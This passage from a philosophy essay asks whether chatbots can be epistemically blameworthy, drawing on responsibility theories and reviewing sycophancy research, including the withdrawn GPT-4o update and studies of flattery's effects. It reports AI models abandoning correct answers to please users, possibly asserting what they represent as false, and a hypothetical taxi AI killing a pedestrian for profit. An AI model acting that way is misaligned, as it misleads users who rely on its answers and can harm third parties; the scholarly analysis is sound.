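The traditional difficulty is that people can't believe things at will. William Alston's example is the belief that the United States is still a British colony, which no American could adopt just by deciding to, even for a huge reward. If people are responsible only for what they control, and they don't control their beliefs, they aren't responsible for any belief. Alston accepted that people can influence their beliefs indirectly, for instance by looking for more evidence, but he didn't think this could explain what makes a belief justified.

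Rik Peels thinks indirect influence over a belief is enough for responsibility. On his view, a man can be to blame for believing that a vaccine is dangerous if he ought to have read more than one website and wouldn't have held the belief if he had. Critics ask whether this makes him responsible for the belief itself or only for his reading habits.

Conor McHugh argues that responsibility depends on responding to reasons, not on voluntary control. He draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that can recognise and react to reasons. Beliefs can meet a similar condition. A woman who thinks it is raining because of the noise on the roof would change her mind if she saw a neighbour hosing the tiles, but a man with a fixed delusion would keep his belief whatever he saw. A responsible believer can still ignore a good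 reason on a particular occasion, since otherwise nobody could be responsible for believing badly.

Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, rejects the assumption that people are responsible only for what is voluntary. She argues that because a belief embodies the believer's take on the world, people are responsible for it and it can't be voluntary. Someone who believes that the bank is open has settled the question whether it is open, so other people can ask for her reasons, and she should think again if they are poor. A cash prize for believing it would be the wrong kind of reason, since it wouldn't settle the question. Being open to this demand for reasons is called answerability. People aren't answerable for a headache, because although it has causes, it makes no sense to ask them for their reasons for having it.

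Other philosophers think a failing must also express something about the person. Buckley illustrates this with two men who deny that humans are changing the climate. Stubborn Sam has plenty of evidence but never considers it carefully. Diligent Doug often researches it at the library, but his community's leaders have cut off the evidence. Only Sam's belief reveals a bad "doxastic self". Buckley doesn't think Doug is to blame, but he thinks people can still hold Doug accountable by no longer taking his word about the climate or by showing him new evidence. He distinguishes this from discounting the words of someone under hypnosis, which he compares to relying less on a broken thermometer.

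### Minimal agents and companies

These points support blaming a chatbot only if it is an agent of some kind. List gives three conditions for agency in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals based on what it represents. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three. List holds that successfully predicting a system by treating it as an agent is good evidence that it is an agent, but doesn't make it an agent.

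List thinks that sophisticated AI systems can meet these conditions, as animals and companies do. People already hold companies responsible. In 1987, a ferry called the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the whole company was sloppy about safety, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks the company itself could bear responsibility beyond that of its staff. Similarly, an AI system might do harm even though everyone who built and ran it had been careful. But List warns that wanting something to hold responsible in such cases doesn't show that the system is fit to be held responsible.

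The comparison with companies gives only limited support for holding chatbots responsible. A ferry company can understand a complaint about its procedures, and see why they were bad, because its managers and staff can. List notes that groups consist of people, whereas people typically only design and operate AI systems. A chatbot would therefore need its own understanding. The dog at the door meets List's three conditions, and List accepts that meeting them doesn't make something a moral agent, although he thinks AI systems might become moral agents under further conditions.

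### Ruthless taxis

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that some AI systems are already fit for a kind of blame they call attributability blame. Someone who blames an agent in this way evaluates it negatively because of what it did and disapproves of its conduct. This needn't involve resentment, and it doesn't imply that the agent deserves punishment or has to justify itself.

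The main example compares Travis, a human taxi driver, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi. Travis cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane, and he runs the man over because nobody is watching and turning round would take time. Tesber's only goal on the road is also profit, and it does the same thing in the same situation. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to morality, Tesber seems blameworthy too.

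Altehenger and colleagues use a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder to answer the objection that a taxi can be indifferent only in a metaphorical sense. On this theory, caring about something means desiring it for its own sake, and an agent is blameworthy for what it does if a desire for something bad, or the lack of a desire for something good, explains its behaviour. So for Tesber to be blameworthy for its indifference, it must have desires, lack a relevant desire for something good, and have run the man over because of that lack.

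On a functionalist theory, Tesber desires profit if it is disposed to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit. On Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella, who smiles when he makes the right step. Seeing her smile sets off a signal in his brain that strengthens whatever led him to make that step, which is why he counts as desiring her smiles. AI systems can learn from rewards too, so they can have desires in the same sense. On a third theory, a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure. Tesber would then need to be able to feel, and Altehenger and colleagues regard it as an open question whether it can.

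The last step is to show that a missing desire can explain something. When crops fail in a drought, the lack of rain explains the failure. The crops also wouldn't have failed if aliens had given every creature eternal life, but nobody would explain the failure that way, because that was never a realistic possibility. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, so its lack of this desire helps explain what it did. Biology prevents dogs and toddlers from having such sophisticated desires, so Altehenger and colleagues think their theory probably doesn't imply that dogs and toddlers are blameworthy.

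This isn't a good way to separate taxis from toddlers. Suppose a surgeon invents a simple operation that gives toddlers a deep concern for other people's safety. It would then be a realistic possibility for any toddler to have that concern, but the invention wouldn't make toddlers blameworthy. Whether an agent could have cared seems to matter more than whether somebody else could have made it care. Altehenger and colleagues also reply that it wouldn't be so bad if toddlers were blameworthy in the attributability sense. That reply is consistent, but it suggests that this kind of blameworthiness involves very little.

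### Caring too little about the truth

Arpaly and Schroeder count the desire to tell the truth among the good desires an agent can lack. Altehenger and colleagues discuss only moral blame for harm, but someone could adapt their argument to epistemic blame. A chatbot would then be epistemically blameworthy for an answer if it gave that answer because it cared too little about the truth.

The Flatterer seems to fit. If it had cared more about giving a true answer than about pleasing its user, it would have stood by its answer of eight months. Its developers could have trained it to care more about the truth.

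But the Flatterer may not care about approval either. On the reward theory, Louis desires smiles because his brain is still learning from them as he dances. The Flatterer did its learning during training, so a customer's frown or thank-you sets off no learning signal. On this theory, it may have desired approval during training and lost that desire before it flattered any customer.

The functionalist theory is more promising, because it requires only that the Flatterer tends to write whatever it represents as pleasing the user. The transcript alone can't show that it does this, because a simple habit of backing down after the words "that doesn't sound right" would produce the same replies without any desire to please. One could test for the desire by telling the Flatterer that its user hates advisers who back down. If it wants to please, it should stand its ground, whereas the habit would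 still make it back down.

The argument fits the Dogmatist less well. People can care passionately about the truth and still dismiss good evidence because they are sure they know the answer. If caring more would only have made the Dogmatist defend its date more fiercely, the fault would be in how it weighs evidence, not in a lack of care.

Even if the argument worked, it might justify only attributability blame, which adds just disapproval to a negative evaluation. But when we blame someone epistemically, we usually think that they should have known better, which implies that they could have understood what was wrong with their answer. A desire to please doesn't show that the Flatterer could have understood this.

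### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models aren't the kind of thing that can be morally responsible. Responsible agents must be able to commit themselves, which means treating their actions as their own and having thoughts that mean something to them. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, since the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks a model's words, like that number, mean something only to their readers.

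The paper's title refers to how a model produces each word. It gives every possible next piece of text a score *z*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then usually picks a piece at random according to these probabilities. *T*, the "temperature", controls how much chance matters. Suppose only two continuations are possible, "eight" with a score of 2 and "twelve" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "eight" about 88% of the time. At a temperature of 2, this falls to about 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always writes "eight".

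Keshet is right that a chatbot whose random draw comes up "twelve" hasn't chosen to say twelve. But someone who thinks chatbots are responsible doesn't have to claim that the choice happens in the draw. With the temperature near zero, chance plays almost no part, and the Flatterer can still give way to its user because the user's objection changes the scores. Whether the chatbot is responsible depends on whether the process that produces the scores includes anything like weighing reasons.

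Keshet says it doesn't, because the scores reflect statistical patterns in text. Cappelen and Dever criticise this kind of inference, since a system that computes statistics may also be doing something else. Keshet's argument also leaves out the later training on tasks with checkable solutions, which shapes what a model says in addition to the statistics of human writing.

The point about commitment is stronger. Keshet notes that a model may write that people ought to keep their promises, and later justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. The Flatterer does something similar within a few lines, moving from "eight months" to "closer to a year" as though its first answer had never committed it to anything. A person who did this would owe an explanation of what had changed. For Keshet, having a model write out its reasoning first doesn't solve the problem, because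 picking the most consistent of several answers isn't the same as endorsing it.

One might reply that a chatbot could learn to notice such conflicts, check the figures and withdraw the wrong answer. It would then be doing much of what people do when they stand by a claim. Keshet would say that this still isn't commitment unless the answers mean something to the chatbot itself. But a functionalist would ask what such meaning adds to what the chatbot can already do with its answers. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) argue in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* that the usual requirements of control and knowledge don't rule out responsible machines in principle. They focus instead on whether a machine can represent itself in the first person.

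### The objective attitude

In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) argues that people should take Strawson's objective attitude towards AI systems because they are the wrong kind of agent to hold responsible. Tollon uses David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into three kinds, each with its own responses. People admire or disdain others for what they care about, feel pride or regret about the quality of a judgement, and get angry with those who disregard other people's interests. Psychopaths may be exempt only from anger. Tollon thinks AI systems are exempt from all three kinds of response, since they don't care about anything, can't justify what they do and can't weigh anyone's interests.

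Tollon disagrees with Altehenger and colleagues even about the thinnest kind of responsibility. Tollon holds that a machine's values are really those of its designers, whereas Altehenger and colleagues think a desire can be the machine's own even if an engineer put it there. They also disagree about the role of emotions. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace part of the wider dispute about machines to an older one about how much reactive attitudes like resentment matter to responsibility.

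The argument about justification needs updating, because Tollon wrote before the release of ChatGPT and thought that AI systems could offer only technical explanations of their behaviour. If someone asks the Flatterer why the savings will last eight months, it will answer that $48,000 divided by $6,000 is eight, which is a good justification. But it can probably justify "closer to a year" just as fluently, perhaps by supposing that the user will cut costs. The question now is whether the reasons a chatbot gives have anything to do with why it gave the answer. People also make up reasons afterwards, but showing them that a reason is bad can usually embarrass them into changing their minds.

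### Apologies and feelings

When someone told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130, it replied that it was really sorry and wanted to make things right. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz compare replies like this with what Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. The twelve features Smith lists for this ideal include admitting the facts, accepting responsibility, naming the principle at stake, feeling sorrow and not doing the same thing again. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can manage only rote apologies, like a bank's recorded message to callers on hold, because an apology requires a speaker who can take a first-person stance and have a moral relationship with the listener. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever users complain, fairly or not.

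Mallory's idea of make-believe doesn't help much here. Pretending that chatbots make assertions can help users learn about the world, but Magnus and colleagues think that pretending a chatbot is sorry usually teaches users nothing beyond the pretence. Pretending might teach them more if the chatbot apologised more for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it was right.

A chatbot's inability to apologise doesn't show that it is exempt from epistemic blame, because people who blame others epistemically often don't want an apology, as in the case of Maud. A historian who invented his sources and then died can't apologise either, but he was still at fault. His case is weaker support, though, because he could have apologised while he was alive.

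Magnus and colleagues think that better chatbots might be able to identify the principle they had violated and credibly signal that they would avoid the same mistake. The Flatterer is far from able to do this. It apologises for a correct answer, which suggests that it can't tell fair criticism from unfair criticism, and that is a more serious problem for epistemic blame than a lack of remorse.

Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they aren't sentient, so they can't understand what it is to suffer or to make others suffer. Altehenger and colleagues deny that sentience is required, and the requirement is less plausible for epistemic blame in any case. Nobody needs to have suffered to understand why this morning's headlines are evidence of today's date. An accountant who never feels guilty can still recognise a careless sum, including his own.

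Consciousness might matter in other ways. If caring about the truth means minding when one is wrong, and minding is a feeling, then something that feels nothing can't care about the truth. Keshet requires that thoughts mean something to the thinker, and this might also depend on consciousness, though Keshet takes no position on what such meaning consists in. Tollon says no existing AI system is conscious. But there is no agreed theory of which physical or functional properties consciousness depends on, so the case for exempting a chatbot because it lacks consciousness is only as strong as the theory behind that case.

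### Training as a pill or as an upbringing

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots can't be responsible because they are like people who have been manipulated. Engineers give robots goals that the robots can't get rid of. Boult's treatment of a similar human case seems to support this. He excuses a man who was tricked into taking a pill that made him dogmatic. The Flatterer's developers did something similar when they trained it to please.

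Altehenger and colleagues reply that how an agent came to be the way it is doesn't change what it is like. Travis may be ruthless because of a terrible childhood or because evil neuroscientists altered his brain. Either history might make it unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless, and running the man over still expresses his ruthlessness. List similarly points out that parents do a great deal to shape who their children become, but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

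If history never mattered, though, Boult would be wrong to excuse the man who took the pill, since he really is dogmatic until it wears off. He seems to have an excuse because the pill interfered with a way of thinking that was already his own. Training didn't interfere with the Flatterer in this way, because before its developers trained it on ratings, the model could continue a text in the voice of a careful accountant or a yes-man, and neither voice was more its own. Training made the Flatterer what it is, so it is more like an upbringing than like the pill.

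A hidden instruction would be more like the pill. Suppose a chatbot normally defends its sums, but a shop that uses it secretly instructs it never to contradict customers. If the chatbot then gives way to a customer, this reveals little about what it is like without the instruction. If chatbots can be blameworthy at all, this one has an excuse.

People, however, can come to question what their upbringing taught them. A girl whose father taught her to believe whatever he said will eventually meet people who disagree with him. She may notice that he is often wrong and start checking what he says. If she is still repeating his opinions at forty, people may blame her partly because she has had so many chances to question them. The Flatterer gets no such chances. Even if it writes one user an excellent essay on the dangers of flattery, it will be no less likely to flatter the next user unless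 its developers train it further.

The closest human comparison is Kauppinen's example of someone who grew up in a bizarre, isolated community and has terrible habits of belief through no fault of their own. But even that person could leave, whereas the Flatterer can't do anything about its own training. Altehenger and colleagues note that machines can acquire new desires by learning, as people do, so this difference might shrink if chatbots kept learning from their own mistakes. For now, the difference is a reason to exempt chatbots rather than excuse them. Courtenage (2024), in *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility*, says that artificial entities are "excused" because of a problem with the beliefs and desires behind their choices, but since this is supposed to cover artificial entities in general, it is an exemption.

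### Excused, exempt or neither

On Peels's theory, a chatbot's responsibility depends partly on what it could have done to improve its belief. If the Dogmatist could have searched the web for the date, and if running a search counts as a voluntary action, it is neither excused nor exempt for failing to look. Without a search tool or any chance to reason before answering, it would be exempt. The Flatterer could have redone the division, so its position is similar to that of a Dogmatist that could search. But neither chatbot could have worked on its general tendency, as a stubborn or timid person can over many years, so both are exempt from blame for that tendency.

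On McHugh's theory, the Flatterer is a better candidate for blame than the Dogmatist. It did the division correctly, and if it would also correct its answer when someone pointed out a real mistake in the figures, then it responds to reasons as well as to displeasure. In that case it would be neither excused nor exempt, like a competent adviser who gave in because his client frowned. The Dogmatist may be exempt, at least about the date, if no evidence at all would change its mind. It would then resemble the man with the fixed delusion. Oddly, this means that the more dogmatic a chatbot is, the less blameworthy it is. Experiments can help show how rigid real chatbots are.

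On Hieronymi's theory, the Dogmatist is the better candidate for responsibility. It sticks to one answer and defends it with a terrible reason, suggesting that the headlines are forgeries. If it believes anything, this looks like a take on the world, and its user can reasonably ask for better reasons. The Flatterer drops its answer at once and would justify either figure. A human flatterer may do the same while privately keeping his own view. Unless the Flatterer also has a view of its own, it has nothing to be answerable for and is exempt. If Keshet is right that a model never owns any of its answers, the Dogmatist is exempt too.

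If a failing has to express a doxastic self, the Dogmatist's case changes during the conversation. Its training data ended a year ago and it had no newer evidence, so its first answer is like Doug's belief, and it has an excuse if it can be blameworthy at all. Once it has seen the headlines, it is more like Sam. The Flatterer had all the figures it needed, so it doesn't have Doug's excuse. Whether either chatbot is exempt depends on how much of a self the theory requires. If a stable tendency to defer or to resist correction is enough, neither is exempt. If a believer must also care about getting things right, or at least be capable of caring, both are probably exempt, since something can have such a tendency without being able to care.

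## Chatbots that flatter their users

A chatbot can change its answer in response to a user without flattering them. If the Flatterer's user had mentioned a grant that was about to arrive, the chatbot should have raised its estimate of how long the savings would last. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a sign of displeasure; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the reply epistemically worse, for example by leaving out a correction the user needed. Warmth alone therefore isn't sycophancy. The Flatterer meets all three conditions when it replaces eight months with "closer to a year", because its user offered a doubt but no reason for it.

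### How training rewards agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged chatbots' answers almost exactly as the Flatterer's user does. They asked five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta factual questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. The chatbots sometimes abandoned correct answers, even when they had said they were highly confident. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

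These models are long out of date, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in the human ratings that developers train chatbots on. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was, and then used those comparisons to predict which answer people had preferred. In their model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer has more of feature *i*, and αᵢ is the weight people seem to give that feature. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, and people also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

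Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose raters prefer the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The scoring model will then score that answer higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In an idealised version of the usual training method, a lead of *d* multiplies the odds of giving an answer by exp(*d*/β), where a smaller β lets training move the chatbot further from its starting point. If β is 0.1, a chatbot that gave the two answers equally often before training will give the more agreeable one about 88% of the time afterwards.

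More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded how agreeable answers were in three collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In a collection that sampled raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. But when users of the public website Chatbot Arena made invalid moral claims, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost.

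Chatbots can also learn to flatter from AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked Claude to write marking criteria for them. They did not ask Claude to reward flattery, but its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time after training on criteria that emphasised the 20 values, and 36.9% of the time after training on criteria that emphasised their opposites, a modest difference.

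### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version praised users too much, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which looked like an improvement on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

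Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later said this was "the wrong call". Two days after completing the release, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

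OpenAI made a mistake a little like the Flatterer's when it set aside a well-founded doubt partly because users were pleased. The company also had favourable test results, so its decision wasn't mere flattery. But its staff could recognise afterwards that they had given the ratings too much weight, which makes OpenAI a much clearer candidate for blame than the model it withdrew.

### What flattery does to users

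In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or were planning to do. Their main result was that the models did so 49% more often than humans. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the reported difference was 48%, and the human rate was 39%. The wording could mean that the models' rate was about 58% (48% higher than the human rate) or 87% (48 percentage points higher). The main chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points.

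According to a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the human answers were top-voted Reddit replies and advice from professional columnists, so they don't come from a random sample of people. One person asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The Decoder reports that the top human reply was to take it home, whereas GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

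Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a flattering reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

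The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. They also measured intentions and letters, not whether anyone made up with a friend. Still, they make it harder to treat flattery as a purely epistemic failing. A chatbot that talks someone out of apologizing may harm a third person, and even people who reject epistemic blame could object to that morally.

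Flattered participants also trusted the chatbot more, rating its ability and integrity roughly 6% to 9% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. On Boult's account, epistemic blame would usually lead them to trust it less. But they had no reason to blame it, because they didn't know it was flattering them, and some described it as objective or honest. The people a chatbot flatters most successfully are therefore the least likely to blame it, whether or not it deserves blame.

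### Friendliness without a reward for approval

Models can become more sycophantic even if nobody rewards them for pleasing people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

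The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, with error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test.

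Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies to check whether any retraining would have had this effect. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Warmth therefore seems to be the cause, perhaps because people who write warmly tend to avoid contradicting each other.

The warm models make it harder to argue that flattery reveals a desire for approval. On the reward theory of desire, Louis wants Ella's smiles because they reinforce his dance steps. The training that made the models warmer involved no such reinforcement. They only imitated friendly text, yet they became more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Some of them may have acquired a desire for approval in earlier training on human ratings, but their extra flattery doesn't show that they did.

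### How much newer models flatter

Models differ widely in how much they flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, and the rates of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the newest models of late 2026.

Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. So a feature meant to help a chatbot suit its user can also make it flatter that user more, although the profiles here were synthetic and real ones may have less effect.

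The models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. This is roughly what we would expect from a system that represents what will please a particular user and acts on it. But a model could also show this difference because it had learned to imitate the way people avoid arguing with someone stubborn, so telling the Flatterer that its user hates advisers who back down is a better test.

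### Whether the chatbot represents the claim as false

A human flatterer typically knows that the praise is undeserved. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* seems to attribute similar knowledge to the withdrawn update, describing its replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI's evidence concerned how the model behaved and which rewards had shaped it, not whether it represented its praise as undeserved.

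Researchers can look for hidden disagreement by asking a chatbot the same question with and without the user's opinion. Sharma and colleagues added remarks such as "I think the answer is…, but I'm really not sure", filling in a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Meta's Llama 2. They also asked for analyses of 15 famous poems that each chatbot could attribute correctly, but named the wrong poet in the request. The chatbots frequently repeated the mistake. For example, one that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" discussed it as a poem by Sylvia Plath when the user attributed it to her.

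These results show that the chatbot gave the right answer in one conversation but not in another, which doesn't establish that it represented the user's claim as false *while* repeating it. It might have taken the user's word as evidence. Or it might have had no view about the poem and continued each conversation in the way that fitted best. The warm models made more mistakes even when users gave no opinion, so hiding a known answer to please the user is unlikely to explain all their errors.

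Probes could provide more direct evidence. The Darwin experiment suggests that what a model says can differ from what it treats as true. In the conversation about chakras, however, the readings reversed along with the answers. Neither experiment tested a chatbot that gives way to a displeased user. Researchers could test this by taking a reading for "the savings will last eight months" before the user objects, after the objection, and again while the chatbot writes "closer to a year". A reading that stayed high throughout would suggest insincerity, especially if the chatbot also used the correct figure when drawing up a budget.

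### Insincere agreement

Suppose the Flatterer still represents eight months as correct when it gives the longer figure. This case is most like that of the human adviser who gives in when a client frowns. Any belief the Flatterer has about the savings is then true, so Brown's account gives no grounds for blame, but Boult's could still allow criticism of the assertion.

An argument based on quality of will is at its strongest here. If the Flatterer had the right answer and gave another one, a preference for pleasing the user over telling the truth would explain why. On the emotional view, resentment would also have something to respond to if the Flatterer has a will of any kind. But a system isn't insincere just because its text differs from what it represents as true. An actor who says on stage that Caesar is alive believes this is false, yet deceives nobody. If Mallory is right that chatbot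 text is a prop in a game of make-believe, the Flatterer may be no more insincere than the actor.

### A real change of view

The user's doubt might instead have changed what the Flatterer believes. It would then be gullible or spineless, and "flattery" would be a slightly misleading word for what it did. Brown's account applies most directly to this case because the Flatterer now has a bad belief to be blamed for.

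A user's doubt can be evidence, so the Flatterer shouldn't necessarily ignore it. Suppose a chatbot gets 9,900 out of 10,000 simple divisions right, and users question 5% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. They will question 495 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so an answer they question is still about 91% likely to be right. The chatbot should check the division and be slightly less confident, but the objection alone is no reason to change its answer.

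If a Flatterer has really changed its mind, it is answerable for its new belief on Hieronymi's theory. On McHugh's theory, it is responsible for that belief if it also responds to good reasons. The argument from quality of will is weaker here than in the insincere case, because someone can care about the truth and still be too easily swayed. The argument would be somewhat stronger if a desire to please had caused the change, as in motivated reasoning.

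### No view at all

Perhaps the Flatterer never had a view about the savings, and each figure was only the text that best fitted the conversation at the time. In that case, Brown's and Hieronymi's accounts give no grounds for blaming it. A human adviser who names a figure without having a view is still at fault, because he could have worked out the savings and knows his client is relying on him. Boult could blame that adviser for a careless assertion, but a system that never has a view about anything probably can't have the concern for justification that Boult expects of an epistemic agent.

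### Positions that don't depend on the answer

On Heil's account, users should trust the Flatterer less in all these cases, but the best precaution may vary. If the Flatterer represents the right answer and hides it, or gives too much weight to its user's doubts, users can get better answers by not revealing what they think. If it has no view, a better precaution is to ask for a calculation they can check.

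Altehenger and Menges could still see some point in reproaching the chatbot if that led it to give the right figure. Sparrow and colleagues would hold people responsible for the answer, whatever went on inside the machine. Those who deny that epistemic blame exists could call the answer wrong in each case, though they might also object morally to the Flatterer's dishonesty if it were really insincere.

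### A vice without an agent

In *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, Humphreys (2025) asks whether training on many people's preferences can give a chatbot an epistemic vice even though the chatbot is not an agent. The idea has some appeal because flattery can be a stable trait that keeps people from learning the truth, and we can see this without settling what a chatbot believes.

Whether this supports blame depends on what a vice is. If only blameworthy traits count as vices, a vice without an agent makes little sense. If any stable trait that gets in the way of knowledge can be a vice, the Flatterer has one, but so does a bathroom scale that always understates its owner's weight. The scale is a bad source of information, but its owner has no reason to blame it.

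Humphreys also raises the possibility of a collective vice. But the raters are an odd group to accuse. In the example of the 55% preference, each rater is nearly indifferent between the two answers, and the strong habit of flattery appears only after training. Most raters never meet or decide anything together, and some may have preferred the agreeable answer because the user was right. The habit is a side effect of their separate choices. The chatbot's makers are better candidates, because they choose how to combine the ratings and can test the result. If they knew about the flattery and kept the same training, they could have the vice in the ordinary sense.

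DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, gives a similar diagnosis of chatbots that speak confidently about things they don't know, such as when a package will arrive. He thinks chatbots have no beliefs or intentions and, despite the paper's title, don't lie. In his view, training on human preferences makes them indifferent to truth because it rewards answers for seeming reliable. He calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter" and says the fault is structural, not moral.

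DeVilling overstates the indifference to truth when he claims that truth plays no part in the reward. Sharma and colleagues found that raters prefer truthful answers, other things being equal, and OpenAI lists correctness among the things it rewards. A more accurate diagnosis is that training rewards truth along with other qualities, which sometimes outweigh it. DeVilling also writes that a model "owes" its users honesty about how sure it is. If that is literally true, people can make demands of the model, which is hard to reconcile with its having no beliefs or intentions. He could avoid the problem by saying that its makers owe users this honesty, but his diagnosis would then give users no reason to blame the chatbot.

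### Cures and what they show about blame

The known remedies for sycophancy are retraining and instruction. OpenAI said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the human ratings so that they don't reward agreement where users need correction, and sometimes withholding user profiles from the model. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic answers by showing the scoring model a request for truthfulness before it rated each reply.

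Needing engineering to change doesn't rule out deserving blame, because people also change when someone changes their circumstances. If the firm that pays its advisers for pleasing clients scrapped the bonus, they might stop flattering clients overnight, but they would still have been at fault before. The advisers could also have stopped earlier, though, after thinking about what they were doing. No conversation could have had that effect on the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI replaced with an earlier version rather than reforming.

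The evidence about instructions is more favourable to the case for blame. OpenAI says the new system prompt quickly reduced much of the flattery, before the company had restored the old version of the model. The model must therefore already have been able to flatter less, and some accounts of blame require this kind of ability to do better. But when Ibrahim and colleagues told ordinary models to be warm, the models often became less accurate, though the effect was weaker and less consistent than after retraining.

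A chatbot that flatters or stops flattering on command may only be obedient. Researchers could test this by giving it good and bad reasons along with the instructions. If it stopped flattering people because they were about to risk their savings, and refused to start again when a shop owner said that flattery was good for sales, it would be responding to reasons and not just to orders.

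## Chatbots that hold to a view dogmatically

A chatbot that never gave way to its users wouldn't flatter them, but it might reject good corrections along with bad ones. Battaly (2018) defines dogmatism as an unwillingness to engage seriously with relevant alternatives to a belief one already holds. It is one kind of closed-mindedness, which Battaly defines as an unwillingness *or inability* to engage seriously with relevant options. People can be closed-minded in this sense before they have made up their minds, whereas a dogmatist already holds a belief (Cassam 2017).

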